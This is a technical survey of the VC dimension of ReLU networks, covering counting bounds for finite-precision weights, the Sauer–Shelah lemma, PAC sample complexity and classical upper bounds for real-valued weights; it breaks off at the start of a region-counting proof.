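# VC dimension of ReLU networks: how it depends on the number of weights and the bits per weight

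## Shattering, VC dimension and ReLU networks

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how rich a class of yes-or-no classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the idea from the late 1960s, while studying how quickly observed frequencies settle near true probabilities. Learning theorists now use it to work out how many examples a learning program needs. For a neural network, the natural question is how the VC dimension grows with the network's size, measured by the number of weights, layers, and bits per weight. The bits matter because a computer stores each weight with finitely many of them, while much of the theory treats weights as exact real numbers.

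### A network as a classifier

A feedforward network is a directed graph without cycles. Numbers enter at the input nodes and pass along the edges to computation units. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017), each edge has a weight and each unit has a bias. A unit takes the vector x of numbers that reach it, computes w·x + b from its weights w and bias b, and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is σ(z) = max(0, z), the most common choice in practice. The last unit outputs w·x + b directly. The network becomes a classifier if we label an input 1 when the output is above zero and 0 otherwise.

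For a given network, W is the total number of weights and biases, U is the number of computation units, L is the number of layers (the length of the longest path through the graph), and B is the number of bits that store each weight. Some papers use W for the width of a layer, so their formulas need converting. In a fixed architecture, the wiring is chosen in advance and only the weight values vary. The class H contains every classifier that the architecture can produce with allowed weight values.

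Here is a small example, with one input, two hidden units and one output unit:

f(x) = c − σ(a − x) − σ(x − b), where a < b and c > 0.

Between a and b, both hidden units output zero and f equals c. Outside this interval, f decreases at rate 1 as x moves away from it, so the label is 1 exactly when x lies between a − c and b + c. The graph has four edges and three biases, so W = 7, U = 3 and L = 2.

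### Shattering

A class of functions shatters a set of m points if it realizes all 2^m ways of labeling them 0 or 1. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of labelings that the class can realize on a set of m points. The VC dimension is the largest m for which Π(m) = 2^m, or infinity if there is no largest m.

Threshold classifiers on a line label x with 1 when x > t. They shatter a single point, since t can be on either side of it. They can't shatter two points, because if the left point gets 1, the right point does too, so the labeling (1, 0) never occurs. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. Intervals, which label the points inside them with 1, shatter two points, because an interval can cover both, either one, or neither. With three points, any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so (1, 0, 1) never occurs and the VC dimension is 2. The 1989 paper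 *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, works through the interval case and extends it to unions of up to s intervals, which have VC dimension 2s.

For the VC dimension to be at least n, the class only has to shatter one set of n points, not every such set. Half-planes have VC dimension 3 even though they shatter the three corners of a triangle but not three points on a line. Memorization, the ability to fit arbitrary labels on every data set of some kind, is a stronger property and needs separate theorems.

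When all seven weights of the small network can vary, it shatters three points on the line. An interval gives the labeling (0, 1, 0), and reversing the signs of the output weights and bias gives the outside of an interval, which produces (1, 0, 1). Switching off one hidden unit leaves half-lines and switching off both leaves constants, and together these give the other six labelings.

This network cannot shatter four points. The labels 0, 1, 0, 1 would require the output to rise, fall and rise again. Two hidden units allow at most three straight pieces, so the slopes would have to be positive, negative and positive. But each hidden unit is flat on one side of its kink. If both units are active on the same side of their kinks, an outer piece is flat. If they are active on opposite sides and their active regions don't overlap, the middle piece is flat. If the regions do overlap, the middle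 slope is the sum of the two outer slopes, so it cannot be negative when both of those are positive. This network, which has seven parameters, therefore has VC dimension 3.

The VC dimension of a single unit with n inputs and no hidden layer equals its number of parameters. The unit has W = n + 1 parameters and its positive region is a half-space, and the half-spaces of n-dimensional space have VC dimension n + 1.

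The VC dimension of a general class can exceed its number of parameters. For example, the classifiers that label x with 1 when sin(θx) > 0 have a single parameter θ, but they shatter the points 1/2, 1/4, …, 1/2^m for every m, so their VC dimension is infinite. Labels y₁, …, y_m are produced by θ = πN, where N is the whole number 1 + Σ(1 − yᵢ)2ⁱ. The sign of sin(πN/2ⁱ) depends only on the i-th binary digit of N, which is 0 exactly when yᵢ = 1. A single real parameter can thus encode any list of labels. Any bound in terms of the number of weights W must therefore use some property of the activation function, and for ReLU networks the useful property is that they are piecewise linear.

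When the real-valued output matters and not only its sign, the measure is the pseudodimension. This is the largest number of points at which the outputs can fall above or below chosen levels in every possible pattern. Bartlett and colleagues note that it equals the VC dimension for a fixed architecture, so the network bounds carry over unchanged.

### The counting bound

For a finite class there is a bound that needs no geometry at all. Suppose H shatters m points. Each of the 2^m labelings comes from some function in H, and one function gives these points only one labeling, so different labelings need different functions. Hence |H| ≥ 2^m, and taking logarithms,

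m ≤ log₂|H|.

The VC dimension of a finite class H is at most log₂|H|. This bound applies to every network that a computer can store, because W weights of B bits each have at most 2^(WB) settings. The VC dimension is therefore at most WB.

A class with a small VC dimension can still be large. There are infinitely many thresholds on the line, but their VC dimension is 1. Even for a finite class, the counting bound can be far above the VC dimension. Blumer and colleagues consider the functions on n binary inputs that a single linear threshold can compute. There are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) of these functions, so the counting bound is at least n(n−1)/2, but their VC dimension is at most n + 1. With 100 inputs, the bound is at least 4,950 and the VC dimension is at most 101. The bound is loose because it counts every function separately, including the many that agree on the points to be shattered.

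### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

For an infinite class, log₂|H| is infinite and the counting bound is empty. The Sauer–Shelah lemma fills the hole. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published it independently in 1972, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis had published the same result slightly earlier. If H has VC dimension d, then for every m

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. When m ≥ d ≥ 1, the right-hand side is at most (em/d)^d.

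The proof is by induction on m. Fix m points, let F be the set of labelings that H gives them, and delete one point x from every labeling. Two labelings merge if they differed only at x, so |F| equals the number of shortened labelings plus the number of merged pairs. The shortened labelings have VC dimension at most d. Those from merged pairs have VC dimension at most d − 1, because each occurs in F with both labels at x, so if they shatter a set A, then F shatters A together with x. The two counts are therefore at most the sums for (m − 1, d) and (m − 1, d − 1) by the induction hypothesis, and these add up to the sum for (m, d) by Pascal's rule.

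Thresholds and intervals both meet the bound exactly. Thresholds give m + 1 labelings of m points, which equals C(m, 0) + C(m, 1). Intervals give 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2, which for three points is 7 of the 8 possible labelings.

The growth function doubles with each new point up to m = d, and the lemma shows that beyond d it grows only like a polynomial of degree d. A class with VC dimension 10 gives 1,000 points at most about 10^24 labelings, out of roughly 10^301 possible. On any finite sample, an infinite class with finite VC dimension therefore behaves like a finite class of moderate size, so proofs that rely on counting functions can use the number of labelings instead.

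The growth function can also bound the VC dimension from above, because if Π(m) < 2^m for some m, then the VC dimension is below m. Most proofs of upper bounds for real-valued weights use this fact.

### From VC dimension to sample size

Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, makes the link to data precise. The learner receives examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution. A classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from that distribution. In the realizable case, some target function in H generates all the labels. A learner PAC-learns H if, for every distribution and every target function in H, its output has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough examples. The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices, which may depend on ε, δ and H but not on the distribution.

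With a finite class, any learner that returns a function in H with no training errors needs at most

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The proof takes three lines. A function with error above ε survives m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad function in H survives is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). Set this equal to δ and solve for m.

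Blumer and colleagues proved the version that also covers infinite classes. Under a mild measurability condition, a class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and any learner that returns a function in H with no training errors succeeds once the number of examples reaches

max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ).

Their proof replaces |H| with the growth function using an imaginary second sample. Suppose a function with error above ε fits all m examples. On a second sample of m examples, it will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes. If the two samples are pooled and shuffled, the chance that all the mistakes in any one pattern land in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2), and there are at most Π(2m) patterns on 2m points. The probability that such a function exists is thus at most 2Π(2m)·2^(−εm/2). By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the first factor grows only polynomially,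 so the bound tends to zero as m grows.

For thresholds with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the VC formula requires 562 examples, whatever the precision. If the threshold is an 8-bit number, there are 256 classifiers and the finite-class formula requires 86 examples. At 32 bits it requires 252, and only at 77 bits does it require more than the VC formula. Counting classifiers is crude, but the constants are small, so it can easily give the better guarantee for stored numbers of ordinary length.

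Shattering also gives a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the examples are drawn uniformly from d points that H shatters, and the target is chosen at random among all labelings of those points. The labels the learner has seen carry no information about the others, so it can only guess on unseen points. After d/2 examples, at least half the points are unseen and the average error is at least 1/4. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, sharpened this kind of argument to show that every learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples in the worst case.

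That left a factor of log(1/ε) between the upper and lower bounds. Steve Hanneke removed it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) with a learner that achieves the lower bound up to a constant, but such a learner may have to output a classifier outside H. For learners that must stay inside the class, including those that pick any network that fits the data, the logarithm is unavoidable for some classes, according to the survey of known bounds in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* by Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026).

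The realizable assumption is strong, since real labels may be noisy or follow a rule that no network in the class computes. The agnostic case drops this assumption. Examples and labels may have any joint distribution, and the learner only has to come within ε of the lowest error that H allows. The main theorem of the 1989 paper covers only realizable labels, although people often credit the agnostic theorem to that paper too. An appendix shows that, with enough examples, any function in H with training error at most ε/2 has true error at most ε, however the labels arise. This partial result helps only if H contains a function that fits well.

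Ben-David and colleagues trace the general result to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and David Haussler in 1992, with a last logarithm removed through Michel Talagrand's work of 1994. The agnostic sample complexity is

Θ( (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² ),

where Θ means that upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. A learner reaches it by choosing the function in H with the fewest training errors. The standard argument is uniform convergence: with this many examples, training error is within about ε of true error for all functions in H at once, so the best function on the sample is nearly the best overall.

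Going from 1/ε to 1/ε² multiplies the number of examples required by a hundred at ε = 0.01, constants aside. Noisy labels can cause this increase, because telling apart two coins whose biases differ by ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, but it can also occur without noise. Ben-David and colleagues study labels that follow a fixed rule outside H, and show that the requirement depends on the diameter of the class, the largest number of points on which two of its functions can disagree. If the diameter is finite, the requirement falls back to order 1/ε, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the diameter and d. If it is infinite, an earlier lower bound by Ben-David and Ruth Urner of order log(1/δ)/ε² applies even to noiseless labels. ReLU networks with real-valued inputs have infinite diameter, since two of them can disagree on a whole region of space.

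## Counting the networks that finite-precision weights allow, from 1987

At a 1987 conference, Denker and Wittner of AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed judging how much training data a network needs by counting the functions it can compute. In *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required* (1988), they imagine a huge number of copies of one network, each with different weights. Training tests every copy on each labeled example and discards those that answer wrongly.

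Denker and Wittner take inputs of N bits and one output bit, and group the copies of the network by the Boolean function they compute. There are 2^(2^N) such functions. If the network can compute all of them, and each example eliminates at most about half of those that remain, it takes about 2^N examples to get down to one function. But there are only 2^N possible inputs, so by then the learner has seen every case and has nothing left to generalize to. A network that can compute only 2^S functions, with S well below 2^N, needs about S examples. Denker and Wittner call S the initial entropy of the network. Denker, Schwartz and colleagues develop the entropy idea at greater length in *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization*.

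In this report's notation, S is log₂|H|, and the estimate resembles the finite-class formula (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε without the factor of 1/ε. The halving assumption removes that factor, but it is optimistic, because two functions that disagree on 1 percent of inputs take about a hundred random examples to tell apart, however few functions the class contains.

To estimate S, Denker and Wittner added up the bits that store the weights. With W weights of B bits each, the network can compute at most 2^(WB) functions. They knew the true number is smaller, because many settings give the same function and the last bits of a very long weight hardly matter. As a rule of thumb, they took the number of useful bits per weight to grow like the logarithm of the number of connections into a unit. If a unit has N inputs and a signal of size A matters to it, weights much larger than A serve no purpose, and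 neither do weights much smaller than A/N, since N of them would not add up to A. The useful weights therefore span a factor of N, which takes about log₂ N bits. For L fully connected layers of N units each, this gives S ≈ LN² log N. Some training methods need another log N bits per weight as working space, but these don't add to S once training is over.

Denker and Wittner warn that exceptions to the rule are easy to devise, and a single linear threshold unit is one. With n binary inputs, it can compute at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) different functions. At B bits per weight, its n + 1 parameters have 2^((n+1)B) settings, so reaching all of these functions takes roughly n/2 bits per weight. For 100 inputs that is about 49 bits, compared with 7 under the rule. The rule may still describe the precision that useful functions need, but it doesn't give an upper bound on what a network can compute.

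### The bound for fixed and free wiring

For a fixed architecture with W weights of B bits each, the counting bound limits the VC dimension to WB, the total number of bits used to store the weights. The bound holds because each of the 2^(WB) weight settings produces one classifier.

The argument requires only that the same weights and the same input always produce the same label. It therefore holds for any activation function, any depth and any kind of data, including inputs that are exact real numbers. For example, the classifiers sin(θx) > 0 have infinite VC dimension when θ is real, but at most 32 when θ is a 32-bit number. Rounding inside the computation may change some labels compared with exact arithmetic, but each setting of the weights still yields one classifier, so the argument still holds. But on hardware that adds numbers in a varying order, one setting can give two different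 labels for the same input, so the order of the additions has to be part of the specification.

The bound depends only on how many values a weight can take, however they are spaced. The fixed-point format in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (2026) uses one bit for the sign, a + 1 for the whole part and b for the fraction, so B = a + b + 2 and the values are evenly spaced. Floating-point formats use some bits for an exponent, so their values are closer together near zero. *On the Universal Approximability and Complexity Bounds of Quantized ReLU Neural Networks* (2018) describes a format by its number λ of distinct weight values, evenly spaced or not. With λ values, the bound becomes W log₂ λ. This is slightly below WB for the usual formats, because plus zero and minus zero are the same value and floating-point patterns for infinities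 and errors can't be used as weights.

The general form also covers formats without a whole number of bits. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reports that researchers have trained competitive networks with only two possible weight values, and large language models with the three values −1, 0 and 1, or about 1.58 bits per weight. If training also chooses the allowed values, listing them takes a few more bits. Sixteen 32-bit values add 512 bits for the whole network.

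So far the wiring has stayed fixed. To let it vary, we can count descriptions of networks instead of weight settings. *Layer-wise Geometric Approximation Rates for Deep Networks* (2026) states the principle in one line: an encoding of q bits describes at most 2^q networks, so their classifiers have VC dimension at most q. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, apply it to the class of all ReLU networks with W weights. Each weight takes B bits for its value and 2 log₂ U bits to name the units at its two ends. Since U is at most W, the whole description takes

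O(WB + W log W)

bits, and this bounds the VC dimension. The second term matters only when weights are shorter than about log₂ W bits.

The number of possible networks also depends on the number of inputs, d, because an edge can start at any input. If a network has a single edge that may start at any of the d inputs, it can copy any one of them. It therefore shatters log₂ d points with one weight, provided the points are chosen so that their d coordinates run through all possible labelings. The bound in terms of W alone thus requires that d not be vastly larger than W. Vardi and colleagues point out that a network that uses all its inputs has at least d weights, so it meets this requirement.

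### A network for small images

A fully connected 784-512-512-1 network, for example, takes 28-by-28-pixel images and has two hidden layers of 512 units and one output unit. The first hidden layer has 784·512 weights and 512 biases, the second has 512·512 weights and 512 biases, and the output unit has 512 weights and one bias. The network therefore has W = 665,089 weights and biases, U = 1,025 hidden and output units, and L = 3 layers of weights.

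| Bits per weight | Fixed wiring | Free wiring, two addresses per weight | Free wiring, one bit per pair of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21,282,848 | 35,914,806 | 22,919,993 |
| 8 | 5,320,712 | 19,952,670 | 6,957,857 |
| 1 | 665,089 | 15,297,047 | 2,302,234 |

The third column uses the encoding that names both ends of each edge. If we treat a bias as an edge from an extra node that always outputs 1, there are 1,810 nodes, so each address takes 11 bits. The two addresses for each weight take 22 bits, which is 22 times the length of a 1-bit weight.

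For such a dense network, the addresses use more bits than necessary. If the nodes are ordered so that every edge runs forward, one yes-or-no bit for each of the 1,637,145 pairs of nodes records the entire wiring, which gives the last column. Naming the ends of each edge takes fewer bits only below about 74,000 weights. Both columns are valid upper bounds for the same class of networks, so the smaller number is the better bound. The O(WB + W log W) form does not show this difference because it must also cover sparse networks.

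If we take logarithms to base 2 and add no other constants, Denker and Wittner's rule would give a useful precision of 9 to 10 bits per weight, or about 6.2 million bits in total. Storing each weight in 32 bits would make that total more than three times as large.

### Different settings, same function

The bound WB counts every setting of the weights, so it is looser than necessary when different settings compute the same function. The most obvious example is permuting the units in a hidden layer together with their incoming and outgoing weights. The 784-512-512-1 network has 512!·512! such permutations, or about 2^7,750. Dividing the number of settings by this factor lowers the bound by 7,750, which is less than 0.04 percent of the total at 32 bits per weight and only 1.2 percent even at 1 bit.

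Denker and Wittner also counted sign flips, which double the number of equivalent settings for each hidden unit. With an activation such as tanh, where σ(−z) = −σ(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. This doesn't work for ReLU, according to a table in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023). ReLU units have a scaling symmetry instead. Since σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every c > 0, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output the same.

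For real weights, rescaling removes one degree of freedom per hidden unit, or 1,024 of the 665,089 in the example. Stored weights can be rescaled only by factors that the format can represent. In 32-bit floating point these are mostly powers of two, and since the exponent has 8 bits, rescaling removes at most about 8 bits per unit, or 8,192 bits for the network. Weights restricted to ±1 cannot be rescaled.

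In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) rule out other symmetries of this kind under a smoothness condition. They show that any suitably smooth map of the whole space of real parameters that preserves the network's function is a combination of permutations and rescalings. They also work out when these symmetries matter. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, rescaling accounts for nearly a third of all degrees of freedom. In a deep network of constant width, the share is about one over the width, so rescaling matters little when the network is wide.

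Other coincidences occur only at particular weight settings. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can be anything. A unit can also be duplicated without changing the output if each copy gets half of the original's outgoing weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses both methods to build networks with different weights and identical outputs. In the example network, a first-layer unit whose outgoing weights are all zero leaves 785 parameters free, so at 8 bits per parameter at least 2^6,280 settings compute the same function.

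Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe further cases in which different weights give the same function. For example, a unit may be inactive on every input, or two units in consecutive layers may never be active together, so that the weight between them has no effect. To see how common such cases are, they drew 5,000 random settings of the weights for each of several small architectures and estimated the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights changes the function. This number is at its maximum when only permutation and rescaling leave the function unchanged. At depth 4, between 25 percent (width 5) and 66 percent (width 15) of the settings reached the maximum. At depth 6, only 1 to 5 percent did.

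Even if those last figures overcount heavily, the bound changes little, because it depends on the logarithm of the count. If only one setting in a hundred gave a new function, log₂|H| would fall by less than 7. The bound would halve only if the number of distinct functions were as small as the square root of the number of settings. Some functions are also produced by far more settings than others, which matters for the bias of random networks toward simple functions but has little effect on the total.

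For tiny networks the count can drop that far. Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018), in *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, enumerated all 4,096 settings of networks with one input, one output and 12 parameters, each +1 or −1. With four units in a single hidden layer, ignoring the order of the units leaves 330 classes. This is more than 4,096/24 because settings with identical units have fewer than 24 distinct rearrangements. The ReLU networks computed only 41 different functions when evaluated at 1,001 points between −1 and 1. Two hidden layers of two units gave 147. Allowing the weight values −1, 0 and 1 raises the number of settings to 531,441, which gave 277 functions with one hidden layer and 689 with two.

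With weights and biases of ±1, every hidden unit computes σ(±x ± 1), which bends only at x = −1 or x = 1, the ends of the tested interval. Inside the interval, each unit equals 0, 1 + x or 1 − x. The output is therefore a(1 + x) + b(1 − x) for whole numbers a and b with |a| + |b| ≤ 4. There are 41 such pairs, hence 41 functions. All of them are straight lines, so as classifiers they have VC dimension 2 on the interval. The counting bound is 12, and even counting only the distinct functions gives log₂ 41, which is above 5. Much of this gap arises because the weights are too coarse to place a bend inside the interval, so the experiment exaggerates it.

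In large networks, by contrast, different weight settings give different real-valued functions often enough that the logarithm of the number of distinct functions has order WB, the number of weights times the bits per weight. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) bounds how many functions it takes to approximate, to within ε, every network with fixed-point weights and a given maximum width and depth. The number of distinct functions can't be smaller than this. If the width and depth are above some constant, there are enough bits per weight relative to the logarithm of the width, and ε is small enough, then the logarithm of the required number is at least a constant times width² × depth × bits per weight, which is WB up to constants. (The paper writes W for the width.) The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it doesn't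 settle what happens in a three-layer network such as 784-512-512-1.

If WB is far above the true VC dimension of a large network, duplicate functions are therefore not the main reason. Some of the gap can arise because a classifier keeps only the sign of the output, which makes f and 2f the same classifier. More can arise because a class can contain many classifiers without producing every labeling of any large set, as with the linear thresholds on binary inputs.

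### One-bit weights: where counting is nearly exact

The bound is tightest at the lowest precision. A single unit with N weights of ±1 and no bias labels an input by the sign of the weighted sum, and counting gives it a VC dimension of at most N. If the inputs can be any real vectors, the unit reaches N by shattering the N points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. The sum at the i-th point is the i-th weight, so choosing the weights sets the labels. Adding a one-bit bias, with values ±1/2, lets the unit also label the origin either way without changing the other labels. One bit per parameter is therefore enough to shatter N + 1 points, as many as a unit with real parameters can shatter.

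The problem becomes much harder when the inputs must also be ±1, which rules out those zeros. *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights* (Mertens and Engel, 1996) studies this case for odd N, where the sum is never zero. A known construction gives a VC dimension of at least (N + 3)/2, and the counting bound limits it to at most N. Exhaustive search, whose running time grows like 2^(N²), gave exact values of 3, 4, 7 and 7 for N = 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the counting bound is exact for N = 3 and N = 7.

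For larger N, Mertens and Engel searched among sets of nearly orthogonal points and found a set of 13 points that a unit with 15 inputs shatters, and a set of 24 for 31 inputs. When they instead added random points one at a time until shattering failed, they reached only about N/2 points on average. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that can be shattered, even if such sets are rare, so simulations with typical data can underestimate it.

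They also found networks with a hidden layer that meet the bound exactly. One has 21 inputs in three groups of seven. Each group feeds its own unit with ±1 weights, and the output is the majority vote of the three units, so the network has 21 one-bit weights. Let ξ₁, …, ξ₇ be seven points that a 7-input unit shatters, and τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ three points that a 3-input unit shatters. Each pair (i, j) gives a point whose k-th group is ξᵢ multiplied by the k-th coordinate of τⱼ, which makes 21 points in all. To produce any given labels, first choose three signs for each i that, used as the weights of a 3-input unit, give the correct labels for all three τⱼ. Then choose the weights of the k-th hidden unit so that it outputs the k-th of these signs on every ξᵢ. Reversing a unit's input reverses its output, so on point (i, j) the k-th unit outputs its sign for ξᵢ times the k-th coordinate of τⱼ, and the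 vote gives the correct label. The same construction with seven groups of seven shatters 49 points with 49 bits.

These hidden units output signs, so they are not ReLUs, but they show that a network with hidden layers can use every bit. But with real inputs, a single unit already shatters its maximum of N + 1 points at 1 bit per parameter, so at 32 bits the counting bound is 32 times too large. We can't tell by counting alone whether a deep ReLU network can use the extra bits to shatter more points, because that depends on what its layers can compute with a long weight.

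## Upper bounds for real-valued weights, 1989 to 2019

With real-valued weights, a network has infinitely many settings, so the counting bound is infinite. Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, note that k parameters of d binary digits each give a VC dimension of at most kd, which is the counting bound WB. They call this "unenlightening from the point of view of learnability considerations", because it depends on nothing about the class except the storage format. They wanted bounds for exact real parameters, which have to come from the operations the classifier performs on them.

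No such bound can cover every classifier, as the class sin(θx) > 0 shows. Goldberg and Jerrum note that the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number, causes the same trouble. For example, label x with 1 when

⌊ax⌋ − 2⌊ax/2⌋ = 1, where 0 ≤ a < 1.

At x = 2^i the left-hand side is the i-th binary digit of a, so this one-parameter class shatters the points 2, 4, 8, …, 2^m for every m. In 1992, Eduardo Sontag used more elaborate versions of the sine example to refute some conjectures about the VC dimension of neural networks.

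A ReLU network of fixed size can't do this. If we fix the input x and every weight except one, a, the output is a piecewise linear function of a, and the number of pieces has a limit that depends on the architecture but not on x. The label of x therefore changes at most K times as a varies, for some fixed K. With m inputs, there are at most mK values of a where any label changes. These values and the intervals between them give at most 2mK + 1 labelings, and shattering requires 2^m. If K is 1,000, the network can shatter at most 14 points by varying a. No such K exists for sin(ax), which changes sign infinitely often as a grows.

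When all W weights vary, the points where an input's label changes form surfaces in the W-dimensional space of weights. The upper bounds from 1995 onward come from counting the regions into which these surfaces divide the space.

### Threshold units

The earliest bounds are for networks of threshold units, which output 0 or 1 depending on the sign of w·x + b. Bartlett and colleagues credit the bound O(W log U) to Thomas Cover (1968) and to Baum and Haussler's *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989). The 1989 proof goes through the network one unit at a time and needs only the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

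Number the units so that each one receives signals only from the inputs and from earlier units. Suppose unit i has nᵢ parameters, so its VC dimension is nᵢ. Now fix m points. The first unit can label them in at most (em/n₁)^n₁ ways. Each of these labelings determines exactly what the second unit receives, so the second unit multiplies the count by at most (em/n₂)^n₂, and so on. The product is largest when all units have equally many parameters, which gives

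Π(m) ≤ (eUm/W)^W.

At m = 2W log₂(eU), the right-hand side is below 2^m, so the VC dimension is less than 2W log₂(eU). If the 784-512-512-1 network had threshold units, this bound would be about 15.2 million, or 23 per weight.

Baum and Haussler also let the learner choose the wiring by deleting edges and units. If it may keep any E of the E′ edges and any N of the N′ units, there are at most (E′)^E (N′)^N choices, and the number of labelings grows by at most that factor. The factor's logarithm is E log₂ E′ + N log₂ N′, which is similar to the number of bits needed to write down addresses for free wiring. So even with real weights, the wiring contributes a finite number of bits, which we can count separately.

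The proof depends on each unit outputting one of two values, so once the first layer's outputs are known, its weights have no further influence. A ReLU that is switched on outputs w·x + b, which still varies with w and b, so knowing which ReLUs are on doesn't fix the inputs to later units. Baum and Haussler conjectured that similar bounds would hold for units with real-valued outputs, such as sigmoids. Pascal Koiran and Sontag later disproved this for networks whose depth can grow with the number of weights, by constructing networks with VC dimension of order W².

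### From running time to W²

Goldberg and Jerrum replaced the Sauer–Shelah lemma with a theorem about polynomials that Hugh Warren proved in 1968. The theorem bounds the number of sign patterns of M polynomials of degree at most D in n real variables, where M ≥ n. Each polynomial is positive, negative or zero at a given point, so 3^M patterns are conceivable, but at most (8eDM/n)^n of them occur. For fixed n and D, this bound grows only as M^n.

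Lines in a plane are the simplest case. A hundred lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, and all points in a region lie on the same side of each line. So at most 5,051 of the 2^100 conceivable patterns of sides can occur.

To use the theorem, suppose a Boolean formula decides whether a classifier labels x with 1, and that the formula combines s polynomial inequalities of degree at most D in the classifier's k parameters and the coordinates of x. Let the class shatter v points. Substituting the points into the formula leaves vs polynomials in the k parameters alone, and their signs determine all v labels. Hence

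2^v ≤ (8eDvs/k)^k.

Taking logarithms gives v ≤ k log₂(8eDs) + k log₂(v/k). If v/k is at most 8eDs, the second term is no larger than the first, so v ≤ 2k log₂(8eDs). If v/k is greater, then v < 2k log₂(v/k), so v < 4k and the same bound holds.

The number and degree of the inequalities enter only through a logarithm, so both can be exponentially large. Goldberg and Jerrum use this to cover any program that computes the label in t steps, where a step is an addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or comparison of exact real numbers. Each arithmetic step at most doubles the degree of the numbers involved, and each comparison at most doubles the number of paths through the program. The formula therefore has at most 2^t inequalities of degree at most 2^t, and the VC dimension is at most

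2k(2t + log₂(8e)).

They remark that, intuitively, the amount of information one can extract from a real number is proportional to the time spent extracting it. The floor function breaks this rule because it lets an algorithm read a distant digit in a few steps, so the theorem excludes it.

A ReLU network needs one multiplication and one addition per edge. Each unit needs at most two more steps, one to test the sign and another to set a negative value to zero or, at the output, to report the label. Since W counts the edges and the units' biases, t = 2W and the VC dimension is at most 8W² + 9W. For the 784-512-512-1 network, this bound is about 3.5 trillion.

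That figure is useless in practice, but it is finite and holds for weights of any size. The result also covers piecewise polynomial activations and a rational function shaped like a sigmoid. It does not cover the standard sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), because the exponential is not among the allowed steps. Sakurai's *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* cites a separate bound of order W²U² for networks with the standard sigmoid.

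Goldberg and Jerrum show that kt is the right order for programs in general, so a better bound for neural networks has to use some property that distinguishes a network from an arbitrary program of the same length.

### Counting by layers

In 1998 Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov took depth into account in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*. They observed that Koiran and Sontag's networks of VC dimension W² get deeper as W grows, whereas practical networks often have a small, fixed number of layers. They split the space of weights into regions one layer at a time and obtained a bound of O(WL log W + WL²) for networks with L layers. When L is fixed, this is O(W log W), the same order as for threshold units.

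With U units whose activation functions have p breakpoints and pieces of degree at most d, their explicit bound is

2WL log₂(2eWLpU) + 2WL² log₂(d + 1) + 2L.

A ReLU has one breakpoint and degree 1. For the 784-512-512-1 network, the first term is about 133.2 million and the second about 12.0 million, so the bound is about 145 million.

The WL² term comes from a loose upper bound on degrees. Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov bound the degree of the signals entering layer i, as polynomials in the weights, by (d + 1)^(i−1), which for a ReLU is 2^(i−1). But a ReLU either passes its input on or replaces it with zero, so it doesn't raise the degree. The next layer multiplies the signal by one more weight, so the degree grows by only one per layer. Signals entering the tenth layer have degree at most 10, compared with 512 in the 1998 estimate. Warren's bound contains the logarithm of the degree, which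 is of order L under the 1998 estimate and log L when the degree grows by one per layer.

Sakurai had effectively removed the term already, in the same conference proceedings. His theorem treats the degree d as a variable, and setting d = 1 gives an upper bound of order WL log U for piecewise linear units. His derivation takes a few lines and gives an asymptotic constant. Bartlett and colleagues don't cite his theorem, and list O(W²) and the 1998 bound as the best earlier results. Compared with Sakurai's upper bound, their 2017 paper adds a full proof, constants that hold for every network with more than two units, and a more exact account of how the layers contribute.

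### The region-counting proof for ReLU networks

Let kᵢ be the number of units in layer i, and let Wᵢ be the total number of weights and biases in layers 1 to i, so that W_L = W. The proof uses a slightly sharper version of Warren's theorem, which counts the patterns formed by whether each polynomial is positive or not. For M polynomials of degree at most D in n ≤ M variables, there are at most 2(2eMD/n)^n such patterns.

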